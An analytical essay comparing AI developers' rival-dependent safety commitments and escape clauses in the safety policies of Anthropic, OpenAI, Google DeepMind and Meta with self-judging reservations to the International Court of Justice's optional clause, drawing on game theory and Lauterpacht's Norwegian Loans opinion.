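# Reciprocal safety commitments among AI developers and the problem of self-judging escape clauses

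## Background: if-then safety commitments and the Court's optional jurisdiction

A reciprocal safety commitment is a promise by an AI developer to take a precaution, such as delaying a new model, if its rivals do the same. The condition protects the developer against a competitor that ignores the precaution. But if the developer itself judges whether its rivals have complied, it can abandon the promise whenever it likes, and it is then unclear what, if anything, it has promised.

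International lawyers know this difficulty well. Since the 1920s, states have been able to accept an international court's jurisdiction in advance, and most states that accept it add exceptions they have written themselves. An escape clause is any term that releases a party from an obligation, temporarily or permanently. It is self-judging if its conditions count as met whenever the party using it says they are.

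### What a safety policy contains

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Many of these companies publish a safety policy, which describes the severe dangers their models might pose, the tests they run for those dangers and the steps they will take if a test comes back positive. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these policies. All twelve contain safeguards for deploying models to users. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run the model without the developer's controls. Nine contain conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. All twelve also allow the company to revise its policy, including any commitment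 to halt.

Such policies began as voluntary documents. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with one, but the developer still describes the thresholds it uses.

Most of these policies center on the if-then commitment, a promise to apply a stated safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a stated capability. In an example from *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), the capability threshold, or "tripwire", is the ability to coach a malicious amateur well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10 percent.

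A model that crosses this threshold triggers two safeguards. The developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot yet do both should neither deploy nor store the model until it can. In practice, this probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

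If-then commitments are attractive partly because people who disagree about the danger can still agree to them. Safeguards are required only if the capability appears, so someone who expects it next year also expects safeguards next year, while someone who thinks it will never appear expects to do little beyond testing for it.

It is hard to tell whether the "if" condition has been met. The ideal test would give novices a model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can responsibly run it, so developers rely on easier tasks. A model that fails basic biology questions is unlikely to make a good weapons adviser, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models had come to pass most of the quick biological tests, while slower evidence, including an extensive laboratory trial, remained ambiguous. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway,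 as a precaution, but the decision rested with the company that had made the commitment.

### Where the form came from

The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, first suggested policies of this kind. Its evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and wrote soon afterwards that it was the first major AI company to publish such a policy.

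Anthropic (2023) modelled its scheme loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. Level 3 would cover models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act autonomously. Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold margin, so that a model could not pass the real threshold between tests. It also promised to pause if its ability to build larger models outpaced its ability to meet the safety requirements, but it has since removed that commitment.

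Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* says the company was adopting its policy unilaterally but hoped that all frontier developers would adopt similar ones. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would not treat its own model as less risky just because competitors' models already made the same danger available. But the policy envisaged loosening the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as reckless scaling by a rogue state.

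Anthropic hoped to start what it called a "race to the top", in which companies would compete to strengthen their safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published broadly similar frameworks. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, agreed to a common text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could keep the risk below them.

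The companies kept considerable discretion. They assess the risks themselves, with outside input "as appropriate", and their approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. The Seoul commitments were also not strictly reciprocal. Sixteen companies made the same promise, but none made it conditional on the others keeping theirs.

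Karnofsky's paper followed in September 2024. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea the year before and was not a neutral observer, disclosing that he was married to Anthropic's president and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage. He nevertheless openly acknowledged the main difficulty, that careful developers might keep such commitments while careless ones rush ahead. As a partial remedy, he proposed an escape clause that would let a developer stop adhering if someone not bound by the commitments came close to building more capable models.

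### Why a company makes its promise depend on rivals

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have a model that has crossed a threshold, and the necessary safeguard will take six months to build. Each company can wait for the safeguard or proceed without it. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number is better for that company.

| | B waits | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
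| **A proceeds** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both developers wait, they share the market and avoid the danger. If only one waits, the other takes the market. If both proceed, neither gains an advantage and both face the danger.

Company A does better by proceeding, whatever Company B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B waits, and 1 instead of 0 if B proceeds. B faces the same choice, so both proceed and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

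An unconditional promise by A to wait does not help. If B knows that A will wait regardless, B gets 3 by waiting and 4 by proceeding, so it proceeds. If A instead promises to wait if B waits and to proceed if B proceeds, B gets 3 by waiting and 1 by proceeding, so it waits. The conditional promise works only if A can see in time what B is doing and B believes A will keep its word.

A self-judging escape clause undermines that belief. Suppose A may proceed whenever it concludes that B has been careless. Once B waits, A can gain a point by reaching that conclusion falsely. B can foresee this and expects to get 0 if it waits, so it proceeds, and the two companies are back at 1 each.

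This result depends on each company valuing proceeding alone at 4. A company that proceeds alone also bears part of the danger, and if it takes the danger seriously, it might value that outcome at only 2. Each company then prefers to wait as long as the other does, and its only reason to proceed is fear that the other will. If A puts the probability that B will wait at *p*, waiting is worth 3*p* to A, and proceeding is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Waiting is better when *p* is above one half. A reciprocal promise then needs only to give each company enough confidence that the other will wait. A self-judging clause does much less damage in this case, since a company that believes its rival is waiting gains nothing by pretending otherwise. However, B cannot check whether A values proceeding alone at 2 or 4.

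Besides losing sales, a careful developer that stops may leave the public no safer if a careless one takes the lead, which is why Karnofsky could propose an escape clause as part of a safety measure. Some precautions may also be beyond any single company. In explaining its 2026 revision, Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights against the most capable state attackers. RAND judged that level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

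### The Court and its optional clause

The International Court of Justice (the Court) in The Hague decides legal disputes between states. Companies and private individuals cannot bring cases before it. It has fifteen judges, and its judgments bind the parties without appeal. It began work in 1946 as the successor to the Permanent Court of International Justice, a League of Nations-era court that had operated since 1922.

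The ICJ can hear a case only if the states involved have consented. As the Court explains in its introduction for the public, this is because states are sovereign and free to choose how to resolve their disputes. Two states may agree to submit a particular dispute. They may also belong to a treaty that sends disputes about it to the Court, as more than 300 treaties do. Occasionally a state consents after its opponent has filed.

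The optional clause, Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, goes further by letting states consent in advance to disputes that nobody has yet foreseen (quoted in Tomuschat, *Article 36*, 2019). A state may at any time declare that it recognises the Court's jurisdiction as compulsory "ipso facto and without special agreement", that is, automatically, but only "in relation to any other state accepting the same obligation". The acceptance covers legal disputes about the meaning of a treaty, any question of international law, facts that would amount to a breach of an international obligation, and the reparation due for a breach. The state deposits its declaration with the UN Secretary-General. Joining is optional, but a state that joins can sue other members and be sued by them, within the terms of their declarations.

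Those terms can include reservations, which exclude certain disputes. Article 36(3) mentions only a time limit and a condition of reciprocity on the part of particular states, but states have added reservations that go well beyond these. Penny (2026) notes in *Compulsory in Name Only* that the League of Nations encouraged them to do so, in the hope that more would join. By Penny's count, 74 states have declarations in force, fewer than 40 percent of the UN's members, and 58 of those declarations contain at least one substantive reservation.

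The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), by Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom, Lithuania, Japan and Botswana, contains model clauses for some routine reservations. These exclude disputes arising before a chosen date, disputes about a named treaty or subject, and disputes that the parties have agreed to settle elsewhere. The handbook also includes model terms for withdrawing a declaration, either after some months' notice or with immediate effect.

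Suppose one state accepts the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation that excludes disputes over sea boundaries, and a neighbour that has accepted it without reservations sues over a sea boundary. The first state objects. The Court finds that the reservation covers the dispute and dismisses the case without deciding who was right about the boundary. If the first state later sues the neighbour over a sea boundary, the neighbour may rely on the same reservation.

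The two states may disagree about whether their dispute concerns a sea boundary. Under Article 36(6), a dispute over the Court's jurisdiction "shall be settled by the decision of the Court". A state may therefore write its own exception, but the Court decides what the exception covers. The handbook's model reservation for domestic affairs fits this rule because it excludes matters that are domestic "under international law", a standard that judges can apply. Reservations like the Connally reservation of the United States fit the rule badly because they exclude whatever the state itself considers domestic.

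### The structure they share

A state's declaration and a developer's reciprocal commitment are both promises that their makers were free not to give, or at least free to word as they chose. Both apply towards others who accept something similar, and both contain exceptions drafted by the party bound by the promise. Under Article 36(6), the Court's fifteen judges interpret the exceptions in states' declarations, but the Seoul commitments name no equivalent body for AI developers.

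## Clauses in developers' safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers have written two main kinds of clause that depend on rivals. A release clause lets a developer lower its safeguards when a rival is less careful. A matching clause obliges a developer to meet a standard when its rivals do.

Release clauses and matching clauses both depend on facts about other companies. Many of these facts are secret, so it matters a great deal what each clause requires when the developer does not know them. Suppose a policy requires strong evidence about a rival's conduct and the developer has only rumours. It must keep its safeguards under a release clause, because it cannot show that the rival has been careless, but it may proceed under a matching clause, because it cannot show that the rival has been careful. A strict standard of evidence therefore makes a release clause harder to abuse but a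 matching clause easier to avoid.

### Anthropic's footnote

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an extreme emergency. In October 2024, the company adopted a new version with a broader exception in a footnote. If another developer had passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without safeguards equivalent to Anthropic's, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required of itself. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the existing danger.

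The footnote set no standard of evidence and no minimum level for Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's own forecast that a rival would soon cross the threshold was enough. If it used the clause, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. These requirements might embarrass a company seeking a commercial advantage, but only after it had made its decision.

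Readers could easily miss how much this clause weakened the policy's commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary on Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, a writer at the company pointed out that Anthropic's policies had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. The writer conceded that readers could still think Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

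### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development.

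The release clause applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on four conditions:

1. It must be able to "rigorously confirm" that the rival has done this.
2. It must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
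3. It must publicly acknowledge that it is making the change.
4. It must keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's and share information to validate that claim.

These conditions are much stricter than those in Anthropic's footnote. The rival must already have acted, so a forecast is not enough, and OpenAI cannot use the clause without saying so publicly.

The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks, however, because the worse a rival behaves, the more easily OpenAI can meet it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent while every developer is careful, and a rival's careless release raises it to 5 percent. If OpenAI then relaxes its own safeguards, the chance might rise only to 5.2 percent, because attackers can already use the rival's model. The same relaxation might have doubled the risk if the rival had been careful.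 The clause is partly meant to allow this, since a safeguard that no longer prevents anything is not worth much. But several developers could each add a little risk in this way, and each could truthfully report that its own addition was not meaningful.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a stronger constraint. If safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and a rival released a dangerous model at 2, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 but not to 2. The same limit would apply to any other company with the same clause. The clause therefore prevents a spiral in which each company undercuts the last, but it lets the least careful developer set the floor for everyone else. No such scale exists, and OpenAI would have to compare its own safeguards, which it knows in detail, with those of a company that may have published very little. The framework also does not specify who must receive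 the supporting information.

OpenAI would also make the decision itself. Its Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders, makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them with oversight from a board committee. The group may ask independent experts for an opinion but does not have to.

OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the clause as a response to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system. The framework itself also covers a rival that only develops one. The difference matters because outsiders can test a released model. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a model that a rival had developed but not released, the public would have to take OpenAI's word for what the model could do and how badly the rival was guarding it.

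OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the release clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the safeguards for a launch are sufficient, one of the four factors it considers is the "baseline risk from other deployments", which covers other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds and any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The framework does not specify how this factor should affect the decision, and a high baseline could be a reason for more caution. But if the group treats a rival's weak safeguards as a reason to accept weaker ones from OpenAI, the effect is much the same as an adjustment, and the four conditions for an adjustment do not apply. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, subject to redactions, so some of this might become public.

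The clause was still in OpenAI's framework when one of the company's models first reached the highest risk threshold. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. On 18 August it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's statement that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers planned changes to monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention the competitor clause. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI applied the existing framework to its new model Astra and designated it Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety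 cases for frontier AI training*.

### Looser dependence on rivals at Google DeepMind and Meta

In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It did not specify how many others had to do so, or what it would do if they did not. This is much less specific than OpenAI's clause and gives Google DeepMind more discretion, since a general impression that the industry is lagging might be enough to justify not adopting the safeguards.

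Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, builds a comparison into its threshold. Meta would stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios on its list and Meta could not mitigate the risk. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own did not do so uniquely. On that reading, the commitment would not apply, so Meta would not need a clause releasing it from the commitment.

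### What replaced Anthropic's footnote

Anthropic has since made fewer promises that it might need to be released from. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, separates the measures the company expects to carry out regardless of what other developers do from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic does not commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

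A rival's conduct can still help Anthropic justify going ahead with a dangerous model. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report weighing its models' risks against their benefits. In the report, it may argue that its own systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose, which it calls marginal risk analysis. This argument uses the same reasoning as the old footnote and can serve the same purpose as a release clause.

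Anthropic sets more procedural requirements for using this argument, though. If the company judges that the risk across the industry is high and relies partly on this argument, its Risk Report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what the company has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally approve a Risk Report by themselves. If marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

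The need for the trust's approval is a real constraint on Anthropic, and OpenAI's clause has nothing quite like it. But Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has no rule that its safeguards must stay above the rival's, and its own staff prepare the comparison that the board and the trust would rely on.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

The best-known early promise that depends on a rival is in OpenAI's Charter, which OpenAI published in 2018 while it was still a non-profit laboratory. The Charter concerns artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of development might become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such a system first, it would "stop competing with and start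 assisting" that project.

Like a matching clause, the commitment in OpenAI's Charter requires more of the company when a rival is careful. But it requires far more than matching a safeguard, since OpenAI would have to stop competing. Under the Charter, this might happen if, for example, the other project had a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. The parties would work out the details case by case.

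That example is at least partly numerical, but it is only an example, and OpenAI would have to estimate the probability itself. It would also decide whether the other project shared its values and cared enough about safety. A company about to lose a race has an obvious reason to decide that its rival falls short on one of these points. It could be completely sincere, since people often choose to work at one laboratory partly because they distrust the others.

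### Appendix A of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic introduced its present commitments on competitors in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) and kept the three scenarios unchanged in version 3.4. The scenarios are in Appendix A, where the company warns that it will often lack the information to determine whether one applies and will have to use its best judgment.

Two of the scenarios involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines by its effect on AI research. A model qualifies if Anthropic determines that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also qualifies if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate (two years' worth in one), thinks it plausible that AI's automation of research is substantially responsible, and expects the trend to bring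 still greater acceleration.

Anthropic has revised this test twice since February. In the July version, it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress level. Until Anthropic finds that a model meets the test, or is about to, neither commitment that could force it to delay its own work can take effect.

**Anthropic in the lead.** If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it must require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay development and deployment as needed until it has that argument. Anthropic has no competitor to match in this case, and the commitment rests on the idea that a delay does little harm while no one else is close behind.

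Clear evidence that something will not happen soon is hard to find, particularly when the relevant work is secret. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned training run of a certain kind was on hold. This was useful to anyone estimating OpenAI's progress, but OpenAI was the source, chose when to release the information, and gave no date for resuming the run. A competitor trying to prove that it had a comfortable lead would have to rely largely on such partial disclosures.

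Anthropic's obligation to delay ends much more easily than it begins. It begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence of a significant lead, but it lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in January, has clear evidence that its nearest rival is a year behind, and needs eight months to make the safety argument. In April the rival publishes a surprising result. The obligation ends if Anthropic then stops believing that its lead is significant, even without clear evidence that the rival is catching up. The policy does not specify how many months a significant lead is. One reason for the lower standard is that by the time the evidence was clear, the rival might already have overtaken Anthropic.

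The policy's clearest matching clause covers the case where competitors have strong safety measures. It applies when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors who have developed a highly capable model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then meet or exceed their "overall risk reduction posture" with its own highly capable models, and delay development and deployment until it can.

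The word "all" makes this condition hard to meet. If there are four such competitors, and Anthropic has an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it will have that evidence about all four only 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). A single secretive company can therefore keep the commitment from applying at all, even if that company's safeguards are excellent. Anthropic also decides which companies are close enough to count.

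Once the commitment applies, Anthropic must match its competitors only "as far as we can tell based on our best efforts". This qualifier is reasonable, since Anthropic cannot realistically promise to match safeguards it cannot see. But it compares overall safety postures rather than individual measures, so it may offset weaker security with better monitoring if it judges the combination to be as good as its competitors'.

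The remaining commitment, general upleveling, applies whether or not the models involved are highly capable. If Anthropic has strong evidence that one competitor has a safeguard significantly better than its own equivalent, and Anthropic could introduce it at comparable or lower cost, it must make a "significant effort" to reach the same standard, but it need not delay anything. This scenario is the most likely to arise in practice. An outsider has some chance of checking whether it has arisen, since a competitor may describe its safeguard in public, but only Anthropic knows what the measure would cost it.

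The scenarios in Appendix A leave a large gap. The commitment for a company in the lead applies if no competitor is close, and the matching commitment applies if every close competitor is demonstrably careful. But if even one close competitor is careless or impossible to assess, Appendix A does not oblige Anthropic to delay.

This matters even for a company that sincerely wants to avoid the danger. In the earlier example, a company that valued proceeding alone at only 2 did better to wait whenever it thought its rival more likely than not to wait. Strong evidence presumably means much more confidence than that. If it means 90 percent, then Anthropic would do better to wait, but has not promised to, when it puts the chance of its rival waiting between 50 and 90 percent. Anthropic also writes that it may pause in cases the appendix does not cover, and would "strongly consider" doing so, which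 leaves it free to be careful but gives a rival no commitment to rely on.

### Who would check Anthropic's findings about competitors

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer the job of "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". No outside reviewer decides whether a scenario in Appendix A applies.

Several other provisions limit the company's discretion, but they mostly concern its Risk Reports. The board and the trust must approve a report that depends heavily on marginal risk analysis, but they do not have to approve a finding that Anthropic has lost its lead or that it lacks strong evidence about a competitor. Appendix A does not require the company to publish such a finding either. Anthropic might still discuss the finding in a Risk Report, and would have to compare itself with its competitors there if it relied on marginal risk to justify going ahead. But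 if it defended its decision on other grounds, the public might never learn that it had considered the scenarios.

External review could make some of this public. Anthropic must obtain a review when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that an outside reader could not meaningfully assess its conclusions. The trust may also request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost nothing removed. They may publicly disagree with the company's reasoning, including anything the report says about competitors.

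Such a reviewer can embarrass Anthropic but cannot overrule it. The company asks for comments within 30 days of sending the report, but the board and the trust can look at the report before the comments arrive. The reviewer sees Anthropic's evidence about its competitors, not the competitors' own records. A separate firm checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

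*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, welcomes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic itself writes that third parties should ideally determine which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate. In the absence of such third-party review, it offers Appendix A.

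### The clauses ranked

The table ranks clauses from most to least self-judging, based mainly on whether anyone outside the company's management takes part in the finding or learns of it. If clauses tie, the one with the vaguer trigger ranks higher. The ranking does not measure how much safety each clause provides. For example, "General upleveling" ranks below the other two scenarios in Appendix A because its trigger is easier to check, but it is the only one of the three that never requires a delay.

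| Rank | Clause | Trigger and evidence | Who decides | What the company must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Google DeepMind, 2025: adoption may depend on others | Other organisations do not adopt similar protocols; no standard of evidence | Google DeepMind | Nothing specified |
| 2 | OpenAI Charter, 2018: stop competing and assist | A safety-conscious project with similar values is close to success; one numerical example | OpenAI, with details agreed case by case | Nothing specified |
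| 3 | Anthropic, 2026: "Anthropic in the lead" | "Clear evidence" that no competitor is close; ends when Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant | Anthropic | Nothing specified |
| 4 | Anthropic, 2026: "Competitors have strong safety measures" | "Strong evidence" about all close competitors | Anthropic | Nothing specified |
| 5 | Anthropic, 2026: "General upleveling" | "Strong evidence" of one competitor's better safeguard, at comparable or lower cost | Anthropic | Nothing specified |
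| 6 | Anthropic's footnote, 2024 to 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards; no standard of evidence | Anthropic | The overall level of risk, including from its own models |
| 7 | OpenAI, 2025: adjustment clause | "Rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group | That it is making the change; it must also share information showing that it remains more protective |
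| 8 | Anthropic, 2026: marginal risk analysis | High risk across the industry, and a decision that relies on the risk from others; no standard of evidence | Management, plus the board and the trust if the argument plays a major role | A comparison with competitors and its effect on the decision, subject to redactions |

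## Self-judging clauses and whether they leave any obligation

### The Connally reservation

In 1946, the US Senate took up a resolution by Senator Wayne Morse for the United States to accept the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, except over domestic matters. *World Law* (*Duke Law Journal*, 1960) recounts that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee considered an amendment under which the United States itself would determine which matters were domestic, and unanimously rejected it. The committee reasoned that if each state made that decision, "it would be possible to withhold any case from adjudication" by calling it domestic.

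Tom Connally, the committee's chairman, proposed the amendment again on the Senate floor. The Senate accepted it by 51 votes to 12 and passed the resolution by 60 to 2. The President's declaration of 14 August 1946 therefore included what lawyers call the Connally reservation, which excluded matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of the United States "as determined by the United States".

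The idea dated back to at least 1890, when an arbitration treaty between Guatemala and El Salvador exempted disputes that, in the opinion of either country, would compromise its independence. But other states copied the American version. France's 1949 declaration excluded matters essentially within its national jurisdiction "as understood by the Government of the French Republic".

Ten years later, France replaced its self-judging clause with one that excluded questions falling exclusively within domestic jurisdiction "by international law", a test the Court can apply for itself. That same year, Senator Hubert Humphrey proposed deleting the words "as determined by the United States" from the American declaration. President Eisenhower supported him, but in March 1960 the Foreign Relations Committee voted 9 to 7 to postpone the matter.

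### What makes a clause self-judging

*If the State Considers* (Schill and Briese, 2009) defines a self-judging clause as one that reserves a state's right to escape an international obligation based on its own subjective assessment. Such clauses usually contain a phrase like "if the state considers" or "in the state's opinion". In a clause that exempts domestic disputes, for example, this wording means that a judge asks whether the state considers the dispute domestic, rather than whether it is domestic.

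A self-judging clause differs from one that is only vague or broad. Suppose a frontier developer promises to delay a model unless a rival "acts irresponsibly". This clause is vague, so two reviewers might disagree about what it means, but the developer has no special right to settle the question. If the promise instead lapses as soon as any rival releases any model, the clause is broad. Anyone can check the condition, though the promise will probably be worthless within weeks. The clause becomes self-judging if the promise lapses when, "in the developer's opinion", a rival has released a dangerous model. The developer may then be released from the promise even if no rival has released such a model.

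A clause can also let one party make the initial decision but give someone else the final say. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may depart from some of its duties in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. In Ireland v. United Kingdom (1978), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that national authorities are generally better placed than an international judge to decide whether an emergency exists.

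Schill and Briese call this deference, and distinguish it from the discretion that a self-judging clause grants. A court that defers is choosing to restrain itself and may review more strictly in a later case, whereas a self-judging clause requires it to respect the state's assessment as long as the state stays within the limits of its discretion. A clause is not self-judging just because its subject is important. In the Oil Platforms case (2003), the International Court of Justice refused to allow the United States any "measure of discretion" over whether its use of force had been necessary for self-defence.

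### Lauterpacht's argument

In 1957 the Court dismissed France's claim against Norway in the Norwegian Loans case, because Norway could rely on France's own self-judging reservation. Sir Hersch Lauterpacht, the British judge, agreed with the result but not with the reason. In his view, set out in the *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Hersch Lauterpacht*, there was no valid French declaration for anyone to rely on. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

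1. A party that alone decides whether it has an obligation has no legal obligation.
2. The clause gives the defendant a decision that Article 36(6) of the Statute gives to the Court.
3. The clause is an essential part of the declaration, so the Court cannot strike it out and enforce the rest.
4. The whole declaration is therefore void, and has been from the start.

### Whether any obligation is left

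Lauterpacht regarded the first premise as common sense. He argued that France had accepted an obligation only to the extent that it considered it had done so, which meant it had "undertaken no obligation" and its declaration was a statement of political purpose. He found the same principle in ordinary contract law, where Article 1174 of the French Civil Code made an obligation void if it depended on a condition within the control of the person who owed it. The simplest example is "I will pay you if I decide to".

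France had reserved only domestic matters, but Lauterpacht argued that this exception could cover almost everything, leaving little of its obligation. Most disputes arise from what a state does on its own territory or under its own laws, such as setting tariffs, controlling immigration or regulating foreigners' property. A state could call these matters "essentially" domestic without obvious dishonesty, even where international law governed them. Even disputes over territory were not clearly outside the exception. In 1955 Argentina refused to go to the Court over Antarctic territories that Britain also claimed, partly on the ground that Britain's own declaration excluded questions within its exclusive jurisdiction.

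If this reply is right, the truth of the premise depends on what the clause covers as well as on who applies it. Suppose a state reserved only disputes it considered to be about its royal succession. It could escape a case about fishing only by telling an obvious lie, which most governments would hesitate to do in court. The French clause was broad enough that a state could usually invoke it without lying.

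Lauterpacht also had to explain why the many treaties that no court can enforce are still binding. He argued that neither party has to accept the other's interpretation, so if they disagree, each may go on insisting that the other has broken the treaty. Under a self-judging clause, however, one party's finding settles the matter for both.

The distinction is useful for AI developers, whose policies rarely name a judge. Before using its adjustment clause, OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has been careless. Nobody outside the company will rule on this, but a critic with good evidence can say that OpenAI broke its promise by not confirming it. Anthropic's duty to delay when it is in the lead ends once it no longer believes the lead is significant. Proof that the lead was enormous would show only that Anthropic was mistaken, and a critic would have to prove what the company believed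 to show that it broke its promise.

Some defenders of the reservations relied on the good character of the governments that had made them. Lauterpacht did not think that a hope of good behaviour amounted to an obligation, and he saw little sign that governments hesitated to use their reservations. He noted that Norway had kept its self-judging objection in the background throughout the case, he thought because it was reluctant to rely on a bare assertion of its own will. This is some evidence that invoking such a reservation can damage a government's reputation, though Norway won on exactly that objection.

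Commercial arbitration offers better evidence of restraint. Under the New York Convention of 1958, a country may refuse to enforce a foreign arbitral award if its competent authority finds that enforcement would violate its public policy. Critics called this a loophole. According to Schill and Briese, who class the clause as entirely self-judging, refusals on this ground have been rare and courts in most countries have read it narrowly. But the authority that decides is generally a court, usually with no stake in the award, whereas a government that has just been sued or a company about to lose a market has a stake in the outcome.

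### Who decides the Court's jurisdiction

Article 36(6) leaves disputes about jurisdiction to the Court. Lauterpacht objected that under the French clause, the French government would settle them instead. He compared this to accepting the Court's jurisdiction on condition that it sat in secret, gave no reasons or excluded judges of certain nationalities. In his view, a state could narrow the Court's jurisdiction as much as it liked, but the Court had to decide whether a case fell within what remained.

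Defenders of the clause can answer that a state's opinion is a fact the Court can check. The Court can establish whether a state considers a dispute domestic, just as it can establish whether the dispute arose before 1946, so they can say that it still decides its own jurisdiction. Lauterpacht dismissed this as a verbal argument, since the Court would only be registering a decision that the defendant had made. He seems right that the two cases differ, because a defendant cannot change when a dispute arose, but it can wait until it is sued to form an opinion on whether the dispute is domestic, and it then has a strong incentive to conclude that it is.

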